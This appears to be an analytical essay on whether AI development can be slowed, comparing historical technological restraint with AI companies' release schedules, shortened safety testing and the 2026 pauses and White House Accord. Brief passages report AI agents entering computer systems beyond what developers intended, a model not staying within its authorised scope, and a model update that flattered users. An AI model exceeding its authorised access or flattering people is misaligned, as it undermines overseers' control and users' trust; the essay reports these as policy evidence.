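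Nuclear power was held back in some countries but not others. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, while France kept its reactors and sold Italy electricity. Restraint may also weaken when a rich customer appears. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a closed reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident.

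Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the experiments needed before it could be used. Much of this restraint came from a taboo in one small profession. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Nobody has yet used the method on a large scale.

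Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier. Ethics boards resisted this, and AI Impacts thinks their incentives explain much of that resistance. Boards are blamed when a trial they approved goes badly, but rarely for blocking a useful one. An AI regulator with the same incentives would probably also err towards delay.

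### The race for an atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a technology pursued out of fear of a rival. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American programme, said he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its industry, unless he knew for certain that this was false. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as calling any other assumption "unsound and dangerous".

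Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a large atomic bomb programme. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), this was because a bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British scientists learnt by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but failed to persuade others. The head of an American intelligence mission did not conclude until November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

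*Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes captured German physicists who were also mistaken, believing they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. They then claimed to have held back deliberately to keep the bomb from Hitler. The Federation's article accepts a similar story, but Bernstein and Cassidy call the claim self-serving, so it is poor evidence that scientists can restrain a government.

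Belfield thinks the American programme may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. If they had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, he suggests, countries might have had a much better chance of agreeing to control them. Readers of his essay objected that this relies on hindsight, and that even a modest chance of a German monopoly justified the work because the result would have been so terrible. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

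Their decision to continue is harder to defend on those grounds. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined to deter Hitler, left in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few others at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned continuing, although they also knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. By then the programme had staff, money and a possible use against Japan, and could continue without a race.

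The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961, American intelligence found four. The United States had about forty at the time. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Belfield offers his cases as warnings and doesn't claim they are typical. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints for new weapons were justified.

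AI companies clearly have rivals, but they can misjudge how far along a rival's unreleased system is, and governments can misjudge what other governments are funding. Such errors would make a developer hurry even if no rival was about to overtake it.

### The cases compared

The table's sums for nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials are estimates that AI Impacts published in 2023. The entries on rivals and visibility are rough judgements.

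| Case | Reward for going ahead | Able rivals | Visibility of violations | What restrained people | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early experiments joining DNA | Mostly scientific credit | Dozens of laboratories | Low before publication | Scientists' agreement, then funders' rules | Seven months; the rules lasted longer |
| Cloning people | Small, slow to arrive | Many laboratories | Low | Laws, medical ethics, frequent failure | Since 1997 |
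| Editing embryos to make children | Uncertain; screening is often enough | Many laboratories and clinics | Low | Laws, professional norms | Until a known breach in 2018 |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion a year | Dozens of countries | Very high | Voters, safety rules, cost | Decades in some countries |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year, shared by the world | Large countries | High on a large scale | Scientists' norms, activists | Since 1974 |
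| Infecting volunteers with Covid-19 | $1–10 trillion, mostly to the public | Several drug companies | High | Ethics boards | Until after the first vaccines |
| First atomic bomb | Possibly decisive in war | One full programme, others feared | Low in wartime | Nothing in the US; time and cost in Germany | No restraint in the US |
| Further countries' nuclear weapons | Security and influence | More than 30 programmes begun or considered | Moderate | Inspections, alliances, threats | Since 1970, with several exceptions |

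None of these cases clearly combines a very large private reward with lasting restraint. Geoengineering might be worth trillions, but a company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. A drug company that released its vaccine a month earlier would have sold roughly the same number of doses. Nuclear power comes closer, because switching from coal could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, but its opponents could point to other ways of making electricity. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could collect the value.

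AI developers expect to collect much of the value themselves, and they already have large revenues. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a related objection to the comparison with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules.

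Violations may also be harder to detect. Anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look like one updating a search engine. Partial restraint could also achieve less. Halving the number of reactors roughly halves the nuclear waste, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, in which case even restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

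Nuclear weapons are better evidence for restraint than Barnett and colleagues allow. They offer an advantage that nothing else can replace, yet states have abandoned most of the programmes they began or considered, and only nine countries have such weapons today. However, the weapons did not promise private profit, and powerful allies often offered protection to states that went without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after five countries had already tested a bomb. It has limited the number of countries with the weapon, but it came too late to affect whether anyone would build it. A similar treaty on AI might keep the number of developers small without stopping the first one.

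### The technologies that nobody remembers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. He has listed about 160 possible cases, though many still need checking. Abandoned technologies leave fewer traces than those that escaped a ban. Mechanize's examples of failed suppression are nearly all famous because the technology spread, so they probably make suppression seem to fail more often than it did.

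Not every abandoned technology is an example of restraint. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because they were expensive as well as dangerous. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, perhaps more because of their weak batteries than because of any social choice. To tell restraint from a poor business case, historians need to know what the people who rejected a technology thought they were giving up. AI Impacts at least estimates the value of what was given up, but it finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, so we can't infer from the number of cases how often restraint succeeds.

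Few technologies have been expected to earn their owners trillions of dollars, so the lack of a precedent for holding one back is weaker evidence than it seems that it can't be done.

### What a delay is worth

If full automation can be delayed but not prevented, the value of a delay still depends on what people lose by waiting and what they do with the extra time. Barnett and colleagues emphasise the loss. They expect automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and the only reason for delay they discuss is keeping human labour relevant for longer.

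The risk of catastrophe is another reason. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose that full automation would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points. In Gan's simulation, a common rule that allowed at most a year's delay lowered the chance by 28 points, though that figure depends on his assumption of a very dangerous race. Someone who accepted that figure would favour the delay, while someone who put the whole risk at 0.1% would reject it, even if both were certain that automation was coming.

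Drago values the years before full automation because employers still need workers and sellers still need them as customers. In that time, companies that make AI for individuals could improve their products and cut their prices, as solar manufacturers did. He fears that after the mass replacement of workers, too few people could afford these products.

He quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below the level needed to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. Mechanize answers that government support, investments and charity would still give most people a high standard of living. Drago doubts that governments would keep sharing wealth with people whose work they no longer needed, and points to oil-rich states whose rulers prosper while most of their people do not. If he is right, people would need to secure a share of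 the wealth while their work still gives them bargaining power. Otherwise, a delay would bring them little beyond a few more years of pay.

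## How AI developers have behaved under competition

A delay can help only if developers accept it, and their past conduct gives some idea of whether they would. Until mid-2026, each company mostly decided alone when to release a model, how long to test it and what to promise. Outsiders can usually see what a company did, but its reasons are harder to establish because accounts of them come from the company itself, from unnamed staff, or from journalists who inferred them from the timing of launches.

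### Release dates and changes of lead

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and released GPT-4 almost three years later, in March 2023. Developers now release models much more often. The table uses dates from Epoch AI.

| Company | Models | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
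| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 154, 93 |

More releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement into smaller steps. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of ability. GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher on this index than GPT-5, but OpenAI took five releases to make that gain, and the first, GPT-5.1, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

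GPT-4 stayed at the top of this index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

The lead changed less often between companies than between models, because a company's new model often replaced its own old one. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024 with o1-mini and o1, and for 161 days from June 2025 with three more models. Google then led for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro. On the published scores, OpenAI seems to have stayed ahead from December 2025 until the series ends in June 2026, though sometimes by less than the index can reliably measure. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error spanning more than ten points.

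Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during those months, so the company with the best test scores was not the one selling most. The index also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners. These figures show that the contest was close, which is when economic models and some experiments predict that rivals will try hardest, but they can't show that the companies would have developed AI more slowly without one another.

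### Reactions to a rival's launch

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept it from the public. CNBC reported that executives told staff that December that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. The New York Times reported that within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. The company also created a faster route through its ethics reviews and planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. It opened a chatbot called Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. Google responded that senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate.

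Google's response to ChatGPT is some of the best evidence that a rival changed a developer's behaviour. Google already had the technology, so a scientific advance can't explain the timing, and it changed its review process soon after ChatGPT's launch. But the launch also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. A company without rivals might have released one after learning that. Google was therefore reacting partly to competition and partly to the discovery of a larger market.

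The New York Times reported that OpenAI built ChatGPT from an older model in about two weeks, partly because it feared that others would release chatbots first. The Atlantic later named Anthropic as the rival that OpenAI's staff had heard about. Anthropic had a chatbot but had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. American scientists had similarly feared a German atomic bomb when Germany had a nuclear programme but was not close to building one.

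Three years later, the two companies' positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red" and would postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

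These accounts are compatible. Nobody can develop a frontier model from nothing in ten days, so Google's launch could have affected only the last stages of the work and the release date. Moving staff from advertising to the main model could have a longer-lasting effect, because those staff would also improve later models.

In other cases, the only evidence that one company was responding to another is timing. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in August 2025 and again in February 2026. If each company had about ten release days during the ten months from August 2025, chance alone would produce two or more matches about 8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because companies prefer to launch midweek. Journalists often infer a motive from the order of events. Saini and Wang write in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic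 released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI, but they cite nobody who said so.

### Less time for safety tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release. Employees told the Washington Post that the company squeezed the final safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week and planned the launch party before it had the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to release the model before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch. If the Journal's sources were right, competition with Google reduced the time for testing. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

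In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, citing eight people who blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week with o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR, an independent group, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

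OpenAI's explanation is partly plausible. A developer that releases a model every seven weeks and tests each for six months would have about four models in testing at any time, many only slightly different from one another. Reusing earlier results would then be sensible. But automation can't do much to find a danger that takes people two months to discover. Outsiders could judge the change better if developers published how many hours testers spent and whether they tested the final version of the model.

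Some safety documents have also come late. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its equivalent in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all three companies had promised to be more open about safety. A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but it shows that the company was unwilling to delay a product until outsiders could read the results. Rivalry is one possible reason, and another is that no company likes to publish bad results.

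In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the behaviour of an updated GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a trial liked it. The model turned out to flatter people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A company can cut corners in this way without pressure from a particular rival, since a monopolist that wanted people to use its product more could have made the same mistake.

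### Delays that developers accepted

OpenAI was willing to postpone a valuable product to make it safer, but not to slow down the industry. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for seven months. It also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the AI race. They expected that waiting another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait the extra months.

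Anthropic says that it trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released the model in March 2023, when the gap to other public systems had narrowed. By then ChatGPT had won the consumer market, so waiting may have been very expensive, although Anthropic was a small company with little computing power to serve the public, which would have limited its earnings from an early launch. The delay probably did not slow progress much, since OpenAI released ChatGPT within months.

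In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, saying that the company needed more safety tests and could not recall the weights once released. On the day of his announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. OpenAI released its own model on 5 August, a few weeks late. The two models later had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI may have used some of the delay to avoid being beaten by Kimi K2, although there is no direct evidence of this.

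Before July 2026, the largest case of a delayed public release was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already given the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their software before the public had access. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The spike fits Anthropic's claim that a delay would give defenders useful time, though other AI tools may have found some of the flaws.

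Anthropic gave up revenue by limiting access to its best model, but it was short of computing power in 2026, so turning customers away left more chips for others. It also stayed in the market by releasing Opus 4.7 to everyone in April and Opus 4.8 in May.

Developers have been willing to delay releases, usually for weeks or months and for a reason specific to the model. GPT-4, the first Claude and Mythos were all at or near the frontier when their makers held them back. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, too, the leader is the one that pauses. However, these delays are probably not a fair sample, because companies have more reason to publicise the dangers they took seriously than the ones they ignored.

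### Safety policies that depend on rivals

By 2025, three frontier developers had written into their safety policies that their own safeguards might depend on what others did.

| Developer and date | Condition | What the developer may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous level of capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
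| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt its own protocols | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Must confirm and announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

The reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which staying out of the race doesn't reduce the danger. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's system, a second company achieves little by making its own system refuse. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second system that might escape its developer's control adds a new chance of disaster, however careless the first developer was.

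The developer also decides whether a rival's safeguards are worse. OpenAI's limits are the strictest of the three, but a company that only has to be more careful than the least careful developer could still relax its safeguards a great deal. If every developer followed such a rule, the least careful one would largely determine how careful the others were, as in Polborn's model.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous, since 2023. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed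 to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

Anthropic's reasons were that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures by itself. It also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

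Critics saw a company abandoning its most important promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic but no more reassuring. He told Time that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. The two readings are compatible, because a promise to pause matters only when safety falls behind, which is also when keeping it is most expensive.

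How often the new policy could require a delay depends on what counts as a significant lead. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex on Epoch AI's index, and a new model took the top place every few weeks. If Anthropic judged its position by such scores, it would rarely have a lead large enough to require a delay. Unreleased models like Mythos could put it further ahead than the index shows, but only Anthropic would know by how much.

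In June 2026, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the whole industry. Scientific American reported that the company thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. But Fortune (2026) reports that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". This is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, and it requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until everyone else agrees.

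### Anthropic's prospectus on self-improving AI

Anthropic's prospectus, from October 2026, helps to explain the company's earlier conduct. Mowshowitz sums up its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly develop better AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

Anthropic warns investors that using AI for its own research may cause its models to "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

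An amended version, filed on 2 November, was more specific. According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail to again. None of its models had crossed its threshold for greatly accelerated progress, but its projections suggested that one might soon. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without substantial human oversight.

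The warnings match what Anthropic had said before it was selling shares to the public. In May, Axios reported that the company saw "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research. Its co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The emphasis changed between June, when Anthropic told the public that the world should have the option to slow down, and October, when it told investors that its business depended on speeding up.

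Anthropic could sincerely hold both views if it thought that slowing down alone would only let its rivals win. But a company that simply wanted to carry on could make the same two statements. Anthropic's response to rivals who were also willing to slow down would distinguish these explanations, but it had not faced that choice before July 2026.

A prospectus is more reliable than an essay in one respect, because investors can sue if it misleads them. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list even unlikely dangers, so a warning is weak evidence that the company thinks the danger is likely. The filing may also make Anthropic sound more commercial than it is. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business.

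Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders could therefore choose for the company to earn less, but it would still need enough revenue to pay for the computing power it has ordered and enough new investment to buy more.

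### Other reasons for speed

Better chips would have sped up AI even without a race, but probably not by nearly as much. Epoch AI has estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, while the computing used to train the largest models has grown at least fourfold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.3 in that yearly growth, and the remaining factor of about three comes mainly from spending more money and training for longer. The prospect of a large reward could justify much of that spending even without competitors.

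AI progress also depends on new methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Other developers had their own reasoning models within months, and the method let all of them improve quickly on tests of mathematics and programming. Competition may have led the others to copy the method sooner, but it doesn't explain why the method worked.

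Many researchers would want to work quickly even without competition. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei ignored the dot-com boom as a teenager because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". The profile also describes how he was affected by his father's death from an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. Someone who believes that AI will cure diseases has a reason to hurry even if nobody else is building it. That person might also willingly slow down if rushing put the cures at risk, whereas a company that feared only losing customers would not.

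GPT-4's year-long lead is the nearest thing to a period without close competition. OpenAI did not release a higher-scoring model during that time, as one would expect if developers ease off when they are comfortably ahead. But larger models had also become much more expensive to train, and OpenAI spent part of the year making GPT-4 faster and cheaper to use. The company's board also dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was reinstated days later. Because there is only one such period and it has several possible explanations, the evidence for any of them is weak.

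### A study that could isolate competition

To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need each developer's internal schedule from before a rival's launch, showing its planned release date and days of safety testing. They could then check whether the developer released earlier than planned or cut the tests after the launch. Schedules also slip for technical reasons, so it would help to compare the developer's other products. If a rival released a strong programming model, for example, competition should lead the developer to hurry its own programming model more than its video generator.

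The study would work best for launches that surprised rival developers. If a developer had expected its rival's model for months, it might have adjusted its plans before the release, and the researchers would find little effect even if competition was strong. They would also need to separate the effect of news that a rival had moved ahead from the effect of news that a new technique worked. When a research result is published without a product, developers learn that the technique worked but get little news that a rival has moved ahead.

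If releases usually miss their planned dates by about three weeks in either direction, 16 launches would be enough to reliably detect an average change of about two weeks, but not one of a few days. An effect on testing might be easier to detect if developers set aside similar amounts of testing time for similar models.

Nobody appears to have published such a study. The schedules are secret, and a developer that shared them would reveal its plans to competitors and might create evidence that it rushed, which could be used against it in a future lawsuit. Researchers also lack a comparison group like the structural-genomics groups that Hill and Stein used, because no publicly funded laboratory trains frontier models without needing to sell them.

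## The attempts to slow down in 2026

Before July 2026, developers that held a model back usually did so alone and for a few weeks or months. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, the heads of four leading American developers endorsed a slower pace, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. These events are the most direct evidence on premise 5, that agreements to slow down are hard to make and keep.

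A lot of money was at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Staff at frontier developers signed a letter that month asking for ways to slow the whole industry. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option to slow down later.

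### What the companies stopped

Several pauses came after AI agents, during tests or training, got into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. The table lists the main acts of restraint. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

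| Developer and time | What stopped | What continued | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Other work; release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Security incident |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Other training; release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Several weeks | Security incidents |
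| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Business with customers | Unclear | Security incidents |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model | Open-ended | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

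The August entries come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the company hasn't said how large it was. One partial measure of what the security work displaced comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that a quarter of the projects in production engineering had stopped while engineers worked on making the company's systems more secure, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. OpenAI's run rate was nearly 20% below its target in late November, but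 price cuts and rival models could explain the shortfall just as well as the pauses.

No rival publicly matched OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week that OpenAI stopped its training. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI therefore stopped without any assurance that others would. The releases don't prove that either company would refuse to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a follower that is willing to slow down races until it catches up with a leader that has paused.

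Withholding a model from release is the easiest of these acts for outsiders to confirm, because customers know they don't have the model. However, the developer may still be using it internally, where outsiders can't see. If the model helps to build its successor, withholding it would reduce the developer's sales without slowing its research much.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the recent incidents could do catastrophic damage.

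He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that delay is useless if safety research makes no progress in the meantime.

His plan had three steps:

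1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that pacing was needed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them said how fast development should go. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the last of these endorsements came nine hours after the essay. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither his reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan.

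Two days later, Altman wrote more specifically that OpenAI would accept going more slowly than it could, but that pacing did not mean stopping. The company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he saw no need to wait for a new law before starting. He had also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, saying that there was too much safety work to do and that a private company could do it better. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more commercial reason, that OpenAI first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic.

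The promise about evaluators spread quickly, which fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top". He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. If so, restraint can bring a developer better staff, a benefit missing from the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and candidates have reason to tell an employer what it likes to hear. He also concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

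The first results from evaluators were useful but limited. The research group METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that help from AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software developer. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

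### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, which had not been among the four endorsers on 12 September, but it covered less than Amodei had proposed. He credits it with encouraging the first of his three steps across the industry. It does not address the second, because each signatory can still develop AI as fast as it likes. Gan therefore expects it to leave the race unchanged. Ya Libnan, republishing an Axios article, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

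### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks after the essay. Mowshowitz reads it as saying the company will admit evaluators on its own, but the rest of the pacing plan has to apply across the industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them. Its business is sensitive to such delays because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue.

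By a rough calculation, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic about 16% of its revenue in each later quarter, or about $2.7 billion at the third-quarter level. This assumes that revenue would otherwise keep growing at the third-quarter rate of about 45% a quarter, and that the delay would push all later growth back by six weeks. Postponing one training run would probably cost less, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. It could also use the idle chips to serve customers, at a time when it is paying for expensive short-term capacity.

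Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic seems willing to accept a short delay alone, but not to commit to a lasting slowdown while its rivals carry on.

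### The statements of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, or later if the safety work was not good enough by then. This is probably the delay already disclosed in the prospectus. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that smaller-scale research continued.

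Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Models at the top of Epoch AI's index have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could well decide which company leads. Such a delay matters much less for the overall pace of progress. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, a year with six weeks of no progress would still produce about 77% more progress than the year before.

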